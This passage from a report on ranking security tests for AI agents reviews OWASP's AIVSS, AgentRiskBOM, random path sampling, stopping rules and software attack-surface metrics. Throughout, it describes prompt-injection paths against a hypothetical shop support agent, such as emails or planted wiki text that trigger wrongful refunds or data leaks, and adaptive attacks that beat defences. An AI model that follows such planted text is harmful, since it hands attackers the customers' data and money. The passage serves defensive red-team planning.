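The survey averages for the ten risks were also close together, covering only 31% of the available range. OWASP takes this as support for treating the risks as closely connected. It could also mean that the experts disagreed and their differences cancelled out.

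#### OWASP's vulnerability score

AIVSS starts from CVSS, a standard score from 0 to 10 for the severity of a software vulnerability, and adds an amount for the agent's capabilities. Let *B* be the CVSS score. The assessor rates ten factors, including autonomy, tools and memory, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and adds them up to get *F*. The multiplier *T* is 1.00 if someone has exploited the vulnerability in the wild, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if neither is known. The multiplier *M* is 1.00 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong. The score is

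$$\mathrm{AIVSS}=\left[B+(10-B)\,\frac{F}{10}\,T\right]M.$$

In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the database from which a public-relations agent retrieves documents. With *B* = 5.8, *F* = 7.5, *T* = 0.97 and *M* = 1, the score is 8.9, the top of the High range (7.0 to 8.9). Scores from 9.0 are Critical. The vulnerability would become Critical if the assessor rated the agent's tools 1 instead of 0.5, which would raise the score to 9.1, or if someone had exploited it in the wild, which would raise the score to 9.0.

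These small steps matter because OWASP tells users to treat all scores in the same band as equal. By CVSS score, three of its ten worked examples are Critical, three are High, three are Medium and one is Low. By AIVSS score, seven are Critical and three are High. A reviewer who could test only three of the ten could choose them by CVSS band, but would find seven tied in the top AIVSS band. The examples describe severe attacks on agents with no mitigation, though, so scores from a real agent might vary more.

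OWASP stresses that AIVSS can change the order that CVSS gives. For paths through one agent, it may not. If every path gets the same *F*, *T* and *M*, then with *a* = *FT*/10 the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{AIVSS}=M\left[(1-a)\,B+10a\right].$$

The path with the highest CVSS score then always has the highest AIVSS score, and the gaps between scores shrink. If the support agent's factors add up to 5.5 and *T* is 0.97, a four-point CVSS gap becomes an AIVSS gap of less than two points. The order changes only if the assessor rates the factors differently for each path, as OWASP does in its examples, or if the paths differ in mitigation or known exploits.

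The formula leaves out the resources a test needs, and it gives evidence from logs very little weight. Moving from a working demonstration to a real attack changes *T* by only 0.03. This is reasonable for a score meant mainly to decide which known vulnerabilities to fix first. A reviewer choosing tests could use the score to estimate harm, then separately estimate the chance and the resources needed.

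#### Do assessors agree?

Strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, which lowers even the maximum of 10 to 6.7, a Medium rating. OWASP assumes weak or no mitigation unless the assessor can show that a guard has held up under test, so an untested guard doesn't lower a path's priority. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their mitigations work.

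Assessors often differ by one level when they judge how strong a guard is. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), which presents a different scoring scheme, two assessors rated 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 18 and were within one level on 29. Most disagreements were about controls that the documentation described but that the assessors couldn't confirm were enforced. The shop might have the same problem with a policy that says staff approve large refunds. If one assessor called that policy partial mitigation and another called it strong, AIVSS would reduce a score of 9.4 to 7.8 (High) for the first and 6.3 (Medium) for the second.

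*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) uses AIVSS to score 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. It also includes a study with eight raters to test whether independent experts assign the same severity bands. Such a study can show that the score is repeatable, but not that high-scoring threats are the most likely to succeed.

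Eight of the 48 threats scored in the High band for at least one way of deploying the protocol. Aviv and colleagues then demonstrated attacks covering all eight, on a test system they had built because no complete public one existed. This confirms that attackers could carry out the high-scoring threats. The researchers would also have had to attack a sample of the other 40 with the same effort to find out whether the score predicts success. If most of those attacks had also worked, the score would have been little help in choosing what to test.

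#### AgentRiskBOM's score for whole agents

A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's parts. AgentRiskBOM extends the idea to what an agent is allowed to do. It calculates a score out of 100 from six factors: autonomy, the riskiest tool, the sensitivity of the data, external exposure, how long memory lasts, and weak governance, such as missing approvals or logs. The score could help a company with many agents decide which one to test first, but not which path through that agent to test.

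Dutta and Moharir applied the score to 13 open-source agents. The average was 53.5, and the general-purpose agent AutoGPT scored highest, at 71.0. Only one agent was in the High band, and none were Critical or Low. Under a simpler rule based only on autonomy and the riskiest tool, seven of the 13 were high-risk. A reviewer would therefore start with one agent when using the score, but with seven when using the rule.

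To check the score, the researchers calculated a second one with different weights. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order, but the scores gave the same label to only 46% of the agents. The researchers recommend using the original score to sort agents for human review. The correlation shows that the order doesn't depend entirely on one set of weights. But the researchers designed both formulas and didn't compare either with the results of real attacks.

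AgentRiskBOM raises an agent's risk score when its logs are missing. This is an advantage over ranking agents by their logged failures, where an agent that keeps no logs would look safe because it has no failures on record.

#### Choosing scenarios and mapping connections

The Cloud Security Alliance aimed for coverage when it selected tests for PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source program for automating attacks on AI systems. It looked for relevance to real threats, a mix of single-turn and multi-turn attacks, coverage of the AIVSS risks, and attacks by several agents working together. These criteria keep a reviewer from testing only one kind of attack, but they don't determine which test to run first.

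The choice of testing tool also limits which paths a reviewer can test. According to the Alliance, PyRIT doesn't by itself model an agent's state, its permissions or the execution of its tools. PyRIT could show that an email causes the support agent's model to request a €400 refund, but not whether the payment system would issue it. To test the wiki path, a reviewer would need a working copy of the agent with real memory, because simulated memory could make a path look safe or vulnerable for the wrong reason.

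Fogel, of the security company Pillar, recommends testing through the interface that customers use. The agent's software may summarize a long conversation before the model reads it, and an attack that works on the full text could fail on the summary. The interface may also display an image from an address the model has written, which can leak data even though the model's answer looks harmless as plain text. A test that bypasses the interface takes less effort but is less likely to find some vulnerabilities, and both factors affect its priority score.

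Fogel also recommends finding out what an agent is connected to before attacking it, by watching for side effects such as a changed database record or a message in another system. In his example, a support agent can read every customer's orders and post to an internal Slack channel, which another agent watches for commands to deploy software. A question about an order could therefore lead to a deployment, but asking the support agent what it can do would never reveal that connection. He would then rank the paths by how much damage they could do and how realistic the attack is.

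His argument for mapping the connections before testing is convincing, and it fits ChainFuzzer's success with chains of tools. But Pillar sells this kind of testing, and he doesn't report an experiment showing that reviewers who map the connections first find more vulnerabilities in the same number of runs.

### Why some tests should be random

If a reviewer always tests the highest-scoring paths, the logs fill up with findings on those paths, which raises their scores further. The reviewer might never test a path that got a low score by mistake. Choosing some paths at random breaks this loop and lets the reviewer check the scores.

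Suppose the reviewer strikes out the support agent's senseless paths and 300 remain untested. The reviewer draws 60 of them at random and tests each 20 times, which takes 20 hours at one minute per run. If one of the 60 is vulnerable, the reviewer should find out why its score was low and look for other paths with the same error. If none is, the reviewer can be 95% confident that no more than 13 of the 300 paths would fail the same test. The test is also weak, because 20 runs can easily miss an attack that works only occasionally.

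Reviewers have to judge what share of the test runs to reserve for random tests. With a new agent and few logs, they have less reason to trust the scores, so a fifth or more could be sensible. A smaller share might be enough for an agent with years of test results. Reviewers should choose the paths with a random number generator, because people who try to choose at random tend to pick the paths they already find interesting.

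#### Attackers who adapt to the list

Random tests are also harder for an attacker to predict. The Agentic Top 10 is public, and security companies advertise that their tests cover it. An attacker can guess that every reviewer tests for a customer's email telling the agent to reveal private data, and try a false delivery note in the customer records instead. If the reviewer tests a different random set of paths before each release, the attacker can't be sure which paths are untested.

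Attackers can also adapt the text of an attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (text that makes a model ignore its own rules). As the title suggests, the attacker can study a finished defence and revise the attack until it works. A fixed list of attack texts reverses this order, because the developer has seen the attacks and can adjust the agent to resist them.

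A weak attack text will fail on a vulnerable path even if the reviewer chose the path at random. In CAISI's experiment, attacks written for one model did far better than the best existing attack. The reviewer should therefore use some of each path's runs to improve the most promising texts. On the email path, the reviewer could use 200 runs to develop attacks and another 200 to measure how often the best ones succeed. The measurement needs new runs because the texts that do best during development usually do so partly by luck.

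### When to stop

The reviewer can stop testing a path once an attack has succeeded often enough to rule out a fluke and they can explain the cause. More runs would add little until the shop fixes the problem. After the fix, the reviewer should test the original attack and new variants of it.

Knowing when to stop is harder if every attack fails. The reviewer should decide beforehand how low a success rate still matters. At the 95% confidence level, 59 runs without a success rule out a success rate of 5% or more, 299 rule out 1% or more, and 2,995 rule out 0.1% or more. These numbers apply to only one attack text, and another text could succeed more often. For the shop, 0.1% may matter on the email path, because an attacker can send a thousand emails at almost no cost. An attacker who has to break into the wiki for each attempt can't try nearly as often.

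Failed tests also reduce the path's score. Suppose the chance that the email path is vulnerable is 20% and all 400 runs fail. If an attack on a vulnerable path works 1% of the time, the chance that the path is vulnerable falls to about 0.4%. If the attack works only 0.1% of the time, the chance is still about 14%, because 400 runs would usually miss it. Another 400 runs would have about a 5% chance of finding it, which gives a score of 0.012. The reviewer should now test the tool description, which scores 0.020, but shouldn't report that the email path is safe.

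The reviewer can also use the score to decide when to stop testing altogether, if the shop can put a price on harm. Suppose one point of harm is worth €50, so that a leak costs €5,000 and a wrongful refund, including the investigation that follows, costs €1,000. If a run costs €0.20, testing is worth the money as long as the score is above 0.004. Even the wiki path's original score of 0.0125 is above that. The calculation assumes that the shop would fix what the reviewer finds and that an attacker would otherwise have exploited it, so the true value of a run is probably lower. If the budget runs out first, the reviewer should list the untested paths and their scores in the report, so that the shop can decide whether to restrict a tool.

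### Which changes call for a new ranking

A ranking applies to one version of the agent. OWASP recommends reassessing after a major change to the system or a significant change in known threats, and at regular intervals. It also advises looking at how changes interact. The table applies this to the support agent.

| Change | Effect on the ranking | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The chance changes on every path where the attacker has to mislead the model | A few strong attacks at each entry point |
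| New tool | The number of possible paths with up to three calls rises from 504 to 930 | Paths that include the new tool |
| New entry point, such as chat messages | 84 more possible paths | Paths that start there |
| Changed tool description | The new text may reach every conversation | The description itself, and whether the agent now picks different tools |
| Broader permission, such as a higher refund limit | Harm rises, and sometimes the chance too | Paths that use that tool |
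| Approval step removed | The chance rises | Paths that the approval used to guard |
| New incident or group of logged failures | The chance changes on paths with the same cause | The failure and variants of it |

When the model changes, the reviewer can rerun many of the old tests automatically. The Cloud Security Alliance describes running PyRIT tests as part of the software release process when a developer retrains or updates a model.

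A permission change is easier to miss because the agent's code can stay the same. Dutta and Moharir call such changes agentic authority drift. An agent might gain a tool that can write data, a login with wider access, longer-lasting memory or a weaker approval rule, while its model and software packages look unchanged. At the shop, an administrator might raise the refund limit in a minute. If the largest possible refund then does 80 points of harm instead of 20, the tool description becomes the first path to test.

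To find such changes automatically, the researchers use a program that compares versions of an agent's AgentRiskBOM file. They made 33 changes to the files of their 13 agents, such as adding a tool or disabling logging, and the program identified all of them correctly. The test was easy in one respect, because every change appeared in the file. If a supplier rewrites a tool description on its own server and nobody updates the file, the program will miss the change. The shop could detect it by saving a hash of each description the agent loads and checking it every day. It could do the same for the permissions that the payment and mail systems actually grant.

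## How does this compare with attack-surface methods in software security?

Reviewers of ordinary software also lack the time to check everything. Their methods for counting inputs and permissions work for agents with small changes, but their methods for learning from failures work less well because a misled agent rarely crashes. Software researchers have measured how many known vulnerabilities are in the code they select for review. None of the agent studies described so far has made a similar measurement for an agent's paths.

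### Counting what an attacker can use

*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) proposed judging whether a new version of a software system is more secure than the old one by counting the features that give an attacker an opportunity. Counting known bugs instead would miss those nobody has found, and counting public security warnings would ignore how each customer has set up the system.

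They sort these features along three dimensions. The first covers targets, which are the programs and data an attacker wants to control, and enablers, which are the programs and data the attacker uses along the way. The second covers channels, such as network connections, through which the attacker reaches these programs and data, and protocols, which are the rules for communicating over a channel. The third is access rights, which determine who may do what with each program, file or channel.

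For Windows, the researchers used 20 kinds of feature, including open network sockets, guest accounts and files that anyone can change. Each instance adds a weight to the total:

$$\mathrm{SURF}=\mathrm{SURF}_{\text{channels}}+\mathrm{SURF}_{\text{processes}}+\mathrm{SURF}_{\text{data}}+\mathrm{SURF}_{\text{enablers}}.$$

An open socket adds 1.0. An installed service (a program that runs in the background) adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. A service that does both adds 2.1, more than five times as much as one that does neither.

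To check the measure, Howard and colleagues followed Microsoft's security checklists, which involved switching off services, deleting accounts and tightening access rights. The total for Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server, IIS, fell 34%, from 598.3 to 395.4. The total for Windows 2000 fell 11%, from 342.2 to 305.1.

The totals are less reliable for comparing these two systems. After the changes, Windows NT still scored higher than Windows 2000 did with its default settings, so someone who went by the totals would have protected the NT machine first. But the researchers report that systems set up according to the checklists escaped Code Red, a worm that spread in 2001, while many Windows 2000 users caught Code Red or another worm, Nimda, without knowing they were running IIS.

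Howard and colleagues themselves warn against reading much into the total, because it adds things measured in different units. They recommend comparing each kind of feature separately, and only between systems that face the same threats. They call it a big mistake to compare a total for Windows with one for Linux.

The closest equivalent for agents is Iyer and Babu's weighted count of the tools visible to a model. The warning about totals also applies to agents, for example, if the shop adds chat messages as an entry point to its support agent and also changes the search tool to use the customer's own login.

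| What the reviewer counts | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Entry points | 6 | 7 |
| High-risk tools | 2 | 2 |
| Tools that use a shop-wide login | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 9 | 9 |

The sum stays the same, although the new version has one more input to test and no longer lets the agent search every customer's record. A reviewer who compares the rows would see both changes.

Even separate counts leave out combinations. The Windows measure counts channels and programs independently, so a socket opened by a service with administrator rights gets the same weight as one opened by an ordinary user's program. This omission matters more for an agent, because the danger usually comes from combining an entry point with a tool. A reviewer can use the counts to see that a new version needs attention, but not to decide which path to test.

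### Dividing damage by effort

*An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) replaced the list of Windows features with definitions that fit any program. An entry point is a function that receives data from outside the program, and an exit point is one that sends data out. A channel is a connection an attacker can use to reach the program. An untrusted data item is stored data, such as a file, that an attacker can use to send data to the program or receive data from it.

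Each of these resources gets a damage-effort ratio. For a function, the assessor divides a number for the privileges it runs with by a number for the access an attacker needs to use it. If *M* is the set of entry and exit points, *C* the set of channels and *I* the set of untrusted data items, the attack surface is

$$\left\langle \sum_{m\in M}\mathrm{der}(m),\ \sum_{c\in C}\mathrm{der}(c),\ \sum_{d\in I}\mathrm{der}(d)\right\rangle.$$

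Suppose a function runs with administrator rights, which the assessor counts as 5, and anyone can call it without logging in, which counts as 1. Its ratio is 5. If the developer requires a login, which counts as 3, the ratio falls to about 1.7, even though the function can do as much damage as before.

The result is three numbers, so one system can be more exposed in one respect and less in another. This happened when Manadhata and Wing compared two file-transfer servers. Wu-FTPD had the higher total for functions, ProFTPD had the higher total for stored data, and the two tied on channels. An administrator choosing between them would have to decide which kind of exposure matters more.

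The ratio is still in use. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* (Rajbhandari, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) builds on it to give each system a score between 0 and 1. A single score makes a long list of systems easier to sort, but it can hide differences like the one between the two servers.

Most of the definitions have obvious equivalents in the support agent. Customer emails come in through an entry point, replies leave through an exit point, and memory notes are stored data that an attacker may be able to influence. The damage-to-effort ratio needs more adjustment. An assessor can score an ordinary function alone because it has its own privileges and access requirements. In an agent, the damage depends on the tool and the effort depends on the entry point, and the model may connect any entry point to any tool. The reviewer therefore has to calculate a ratio for each path from an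 entry point to a tool.

The earlier priority score, *pH*/*C*, also leaves out attacker effort, since *C* is the reviewer's cost of testing. A tester with a staff login can plant text in the wiki in seconds, but an attacker first has to steal a login. With the log evidence included, the wiki path scored 0.074 and the email path 0.050. If the reviewer thinks an attacker is only a fifth as likely to get text into the wiki as into an email, the wiki path's score falls to about 0.015, and the reviewer tests the email path first.

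### Using crashes to find exposed code

An attack starts at an entry point, but the attacker's data then passes through other functions, any of which may contain the flaw. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (Theisen, Herzig and colleagues, 2015) notes that Manadhata and Wing measured the functions that take in outside data directly, but left identifying those that receive it indirectly to later work. Manadhata and Wing's approach also required expert judgement and manual effort.

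Reviewers can find some of this code automatically from crash records. When a program crashes, the operating system can save a stack trace, which lists the functions that were in progress and the order in which they called one another. The researchers listed for review all code that appeared in a crash trace. They reasoned that a user's activity had reached and stressed this code, so an attacker might be able to reach it too. Theisen adds in *Automated Attack Surface Approximation* that attackers already use stack traces to decide where to look for flaws.

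Some of the Windows 8 traces came from fuzzing by Microsoft's own testers. The rest came from customers' machines, either from programs running without administrator rights (user mode) or from the core of the operating system (the kernel). The researchers removed crashes caused by faulty hardware. When a trace named a function that existed in several files, they listed all of those files, because they preferred including extra files to missing some.

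They then checked how many of the known Windows 8 vulnerabilities were in the listed binaries (files of compiled code). *Risk-based attack surface approximation* (Theisen, Murphy and Williams, 2017) did the same for the source files of the Firefox browser. The table's last column is the share of vulnerabilities divided by the share of code, so a random selection would score about 1.

| Crash records | Share of code selected | Share of known vulnerabilities | Concentration |
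|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 8, fuzzing | 0.9% of binaries | 14.9% | about 17 |
| Windows 8, kernel | 7.1% of binaries | 40.6% | 5.7 |
| Windows 8, user mode | 40.2% of binaries | 66.7% | 1.7 |
| Windows 8, user mode and kernel | 48.4% of binaries | 94.6% | 2.0 |
| Firefox | 15.8% of files | 73.6% | 4.7 |

The user-mode and kernel shares add up to 47.3% of the binaries, so the combined Windows selection should contain at most that much. One of the published percentages must be slightly off, but the error is too small to affect the conclusions.

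#### A shorter list finds less

Fuzzing crashes identified only 32 binaries, but these contained about a seventh of the known vulnerabilities. A reviewer with only a week should start there, but would miss the other 85% by stopping there. The combined list misses only 5.4% of the vulnerabilities, but it covers nearly half of Windows.

Concentration alone is therefore a poor way to compare lists of different lengths. A list that contains 48.4% of the binaries can't score above 2.1 even if it includes every vulnerability, so the combined Windows list did about as well as a list of its length could.

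In an earlier analysis of Firefox, Theisen showed the trade-off within a single set of crash records by varying how often a file had to appear in crash traces before it went on the list.

| Minimum number of appearances | Files on the list | Known flaws in them | Share of all known flaws | Files per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,998 | 282 | 72.1% | 18 |
| 10 | 2,691 | 239 | 61.1% | 11 |
| 30 | 1,853 | 210 | 53.7% | 9 |
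| 77 | 1,244 | 187 | 47.8% | 7 |
| 140 | 969 | 162 | 41.4% | 6 |
| No minimum (all files) | 59,437 | 391 | 100% | 152 |

The reviewer can use the table to decide when to stop. The 969 files that appear most often in the crash traces contain one flaw for every six files. The next 4,029 files contain another 120 flaws, or one for every 34 files. The remaining 54,439 files never appear in the traces. They contain only one flaw for every 500 files, but that still adds up to 109 flaws, more than a quarter of the total.

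More elaborate predictions hardly improved on simply listing every file that had appeared in a crash. In *Strengthening the Evidence that Attack Surfaces Can Be Approximated with Stack Traces*, Theisen, Krishna and Williams trained a model to predict vulnerable Firefox files from their appearances in crashes, how often developers had changed them and how many people had worked on them. The model found 80% of the vulnerable files, but only one in 25 of its warnings was correct. The simple list found 72.1% of the flaws, at one for every 18 files.

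#### How far to trust the percentages

All these figures count only vulnerabilities that someone had already found. Because developers investigate crashes, they may find a larger share of the flaws in code that crashes than in other code. Theisen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on known vulnerabilities could introduce bias, and that without a complete map of the attack surface they can't tell what their list leaves out.

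The percentages also count every binary equally, regardless of size. A larger binary has more code that can crash or be vulnerable. If the selected 48.4% of binaries contained 80% of the code in Windows, for example, they would have only about 1.2 times the average number of vulnerabilities per line of code.

The Firefox results also don't show whether crashes can predict later vulnerabilities, because the earlier analysis took both from the same period, between May 2010 and March 2012. A list made from one year's crashes might do worse at predicting the next year's vulnerabilities.

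#### From crash records to agent traces

The trace of a logged agent failure is the counterpart of a software crash record. It shows the sequence of tool calls, as a stack trace shows function calls, and the reviewer can add that path to the list of tests. But a trace doesn't show why the model made each call, and logs miss many successful attacks because nothing about those attacks looks wrong.

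Traces of successful runs are also useful because they show which paths the agent follows in ordinary work, including paths the reviewer didn't think of. Perhaps only 30 of the support agent's 504 possible paths ever appear in the logs. Those 30 are a reasonable place to start, but a path's absence from the logs is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker will try to make the agent do things it doesn't normally do.

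A company that can't keep every trace can keep a sample, at some risk. Theisen and colleagues found that a random 10% of the Firefox crashes led them to 3% fewer vulnerabilities than the full set did. For Windows 8.1, using 40% of the crashes made no significant difference. Sampling works because much of the vulnerable code appears in many crashes. A file that appears in 20 crashes has an 88% chance of appearing in a 10% sample, but a file that appears in one crash has only a 10% chance. An attack on the support agent may appear in a single trace, so the shop should keep every trace that includes a refund or an email to a new address, and sample the rest.

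### Ranking flaws that are already known

Once reviewers know a program has a flaw, they need to decide how urgent it is. Theisen and colleagues give the example of a function that handles overlong input badly. If no outsider can pass input to that function, the flaw has a lower priority, unless a later change to the code or configuration exposes it.

In *Using Attack Surface Entry Points and Reachability Analysis to Assess the Risk of Software Vulnerability Exploitability*, Younis, Malaiya and Ray (2014) assess known vulnerabilities by looking for a route through the program's calls from an entry point to the vulnerable function. They also look for dangerous system calls, which are requests to the operating system that an attacker could misuse. A vulnerability with both is more urgent than one that no entry point leads to.

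The same check works on an agent up to the model call. PRISM and similar methods estimate whether text gets through the model, but they can't rule it out as firmly as missing code can. Reviewers can still use the check on the code behind each tool to see whether an argument the model supplies can reach a flawed function.

Reachable flaws are common, but attackers exploit only some of them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA therefore keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a published vulnerability within the next 30 days.

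The CISA catalogue lists vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited, while a vulnerability can have a high EPSS score before anyone has exploited it. Neither measures how likely a particular company is to be attacked. If 1,000 vulnerabilities each have an EPSS score of 2%, attackers will probably exploit about 20 of them somewhere in the world, but a company that doesn't run the affected software isn't exposed to any of them.

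Both systems identify vulnerabilities by CVE number, so they can cover flaws in agent frameworks and MCP servers. They could include the flaws with CVE numbers that AgentFuzz and VIPER-MCP found. A reviewer at the shop should look up every component the agent uses, since this takes little time and requires no test runs.

The path from a customer's email to a wrongful refund has no CVE number, because it depends on the shop's own prompt, permissions and refund rules. No other company has exactly the same path, so there is no record of attacks on it. A rough equivalent of EPSS for agents would need a shared record of attacks, including failed ones, sorted by entry point, tool and model. Published incident reports contain few failed attempts, and without those nobody can calculate how often a given kind of attack works.

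### Five differences that affect the methods

The table compares ordinary software and agents on the properties that these methods depend on.

| Question | Ordinary software | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Are the entry points fixed? | Until the code or configuration changes | The connections are, but the people who can write through them change |
| Does code determine the paths? | Mostly | Only before and after the model call |
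| Is a failure unambiguous? | A crash is, but a data leak may not be | Rarely |
| Does a ranking survive an update? | For code that the update doesn't affect | For flaws in tool code, but not reliably for attacks that mislead the model |
| Does a fix close the path? | Usually, if it covers every variant | If it limits the tool, but rarely if it only changes the model's behaviour |

#### Entry points

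An administrator can list a computer's open sockets in seconds. The list changes only when someone changes the system, though users may not notice the change, as happened to some Windows 2000 users with a web server running.

A reviewer can list an agent's connections almost as easily, but the list doesn't show who writes the text that comes through them. When the shop adds a field for delivery notes to its order form, any customer can start writing to the support agent, even though the agent's connection to the customer database hasn't changed. The web team might add the field without knowing that the agent exists. A reviewer therefore needs to hear about changes to forms, wikis and suppliers' tools, as well as changes to the agent.

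#### Paths

Ordinary software usually takes the same path through its code when a tester repeats an input from the same starting state. Some programs are less predictable, for instance when several processes compete for the same data, but testers treat this as a special case. If a fuzzer can't reach a function in millions of runs, the tester has some reason to think an attacker will also find it hard to reach.

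With an agent, the model's output determines the path on each run, and even ChainFuzzer's step-by-step requests often failed at first to produce the intended chain. The reviewer therefore has to estimate how often a path runs, and an attacker with better wording may still trigger a path that never ran in 20 attempts.

#### Failures

Howard and colleagues define a system's vulnerabilities through the difference between what it does and what its developers intended. If Beh(*X*) is the set of all the ways that *X* can run, the unintended behaviour is

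$$\mathrm{Vul}=\mathrm{Beh}(\mathrm{Actual})-\mathrm{Beh}(\mathrm{Intended}).$$

A program that should reject any input longer than 512 characters, but runs part of it as code, is clearly not doing what its developer intended. Developers almost never intend a crash, so a fuzzer can flag one as a fault without a description of what the program should do. But a crash is only a hint of a vulnerability, since most of the Firefox files that appeared in crash traces had no known vulnerabilities.

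For the support agent, the reviewer has to write down the intended behaviour before looking for violations. This is easy for a rule such as "never refund more than the customer paid", which the payment system can check. It is harder when a customer claims to have returned a kettle, because the refund is wrong only if the warehouse never received it. It may be impossible for an instruction like "be generous with loyal customers", because two staff might disagree about the same refund. A reviewer who wants to test a path that depends on such an instruction should first ask the shop for a clearer rule, which might also make the agent safer.

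#### Updates

When developers change three functions in a 200-function program, a reviewer can compare the two versions, find the code that depends on those three, and leave the rest of the ranking alone. The reviewer can't do this with a new model, because even if its developer describes what has improved, the reviewer can't identify a part of the model that stayed the same.

Sakib and colleagues' results suggest that replacing one model with another could reverse the ranking of two entry points, while the flaws in tool code that VIPER-MCP found hardly depended on the model. The reviewer could therefore keep one ranking for flaws in the tools, updated when the code changes, and another for attacks that mislead the model, redone for each model version.

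#### Fixes

One of the Windows flaws that Howard and colleagues describe was in the component that displayed web pages. An attacker could reach it through a web page or an email, because the browser and the mail program both used the component. The component did not check the length of an embedded object, so adding that check in one place would block both routes.

Software fixes can also be incomplete. Theisen and colleagues mention researchers who altered the inputs from old crashes to find fixes that didn't cover every variant. Reviewers of agents do much the same when they turn a logged failure into several differently worded tests.

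A fix that makes a model less likely to follow planted text usually lowers the attack success rate, but not to zero, so an attacker who can keep sending emails may still succeed. The fix may also work at only one entry point, as happened when Sakib and colleagues tested repeating the user's request.

The shop can get closer to a software fix by changing the tool. A refund limit in the payment system applies to every entry point and every model. The reviewer can then treat overpayment as an ordinary software problem and look for gaps in the limit, such as by requesting two refunds for the same order.

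### Checking the reviewer's own choice of paths

Theisen and colleagues' main question was what share of the vulnerabilities lies in the part that the reviewer selected, and it also applies to agents. For an agent, the reviewer would choose a set of paths, record the choice with a date, and later count how many of the confirmed vulnerabilities were on those paths. Recording the choice beforehand prevents the reviewer from adding a path after hearing about an attack on it.

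Let *P* be all possible paths, *S* the paths selected beforehand and *V* the vulnerabilities that people confirm later. If *V*<sub>S</sub> is the part of *V* that lies on selected paths, and *c* is the cost of testing a set of paths, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|V_S|}{|V|},\qquad \text{concentration}=\frac{|V_S|/|V|}{c(S)/c(P)}.$$

Counting the effort needed to test the paths, instead of the number of paths, avoids the problem with large and small binaries. A path that needs two conversations per test counts twice as much as a path that needs one.

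If people tested only the selected paths, every vulnerability they found would be on one of those paths, and coverage would be 100% however badly the reviewer had chosen. Someone also has to test other paths, with attacks of the same quality and the same number of runs.

Suppose the shop's reviewer selects 50 of the 504 paths, about 10%, and tests all of them. The reviewer also tests 50 of the other 454 paths, chosen at random. For simplicity, every path takes the same effort to test and has at most one vulnerability.

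| | Paths | Tested | Vulnerable paths found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 50 | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| Not selected | 454 | 50 | 1 | about 9 |

An estimated 6 of about 15 vulnerabilities were on the selected paths, so coverage is about 40% and concentration about 4. The concentration is close to the Firefox result, but the coverage is much lower. This would suggest that the reviewer's evidence is useful but the list of paths is too short.

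The estimate is also very uncertain. Finding one vulnerable path in a sample of 50 gives a 95% confidence interval of one to about 48 vulnerable paths among the 454. Coverage could therefore be anywhere from 11%, which is hardly better than chance, to 86%. These tests would already take two weeks, at 200 runs per path and one minute per run. Windows and Firefox had many known vulnerabilities to count, but a single shop has few, so companies with similar agents would have to pool their results.

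The reviewer also has to decide what counts as one vulnerability. If the email tool accepts any address, an attacker might exploit this flaw on dozens of paths, and counting each path separately would let one mistake dominate the result. It is better to count each cause that needs its own fix. A cause that affects several paths counts as covered if the reviewer selected at least one path that would have revealed it.

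Reports from outsiders could replace some of the random tests. A company that pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities could keep its list secret and check their findings against it. Outsiders don't choose paths at random either, and they may neglect the wiki because they can't log in to it. But their habits differ from the reviewer's, so they can reveal some of what the reviewer overlooks.

Some agent studies have carried out parts of this test. Liu and colleagues inspected operations that AgentFuzz had cleared, but they measured success at choosing and attacking a target together. Ananto and colleagues compared selected and unselected tests, but they studied the choice of checks rather than paths.

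A full test would also compare the reviewer's list with simpler ones of the same cost, such as a random selection or a list that starts with the 24 paths that need only one tool call. If a simpler list covered just as many vulnerabilities, the shop could stop paying for the code analysis and log review behind the reviewer's list. The reviewer could also make a separate list from each kind of evidence, as Theisen and colleagues did with fuzzing, user-mode and kernel crashes, to see which kind reveals vulnerabilities that the others miss.

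Repeating the test after a model update would show how quickly a list goes out of date. If the same list covered 80% of the vulnerabilities with the old model and 40% with the new one, the reviewer would know to make a new list after every update.
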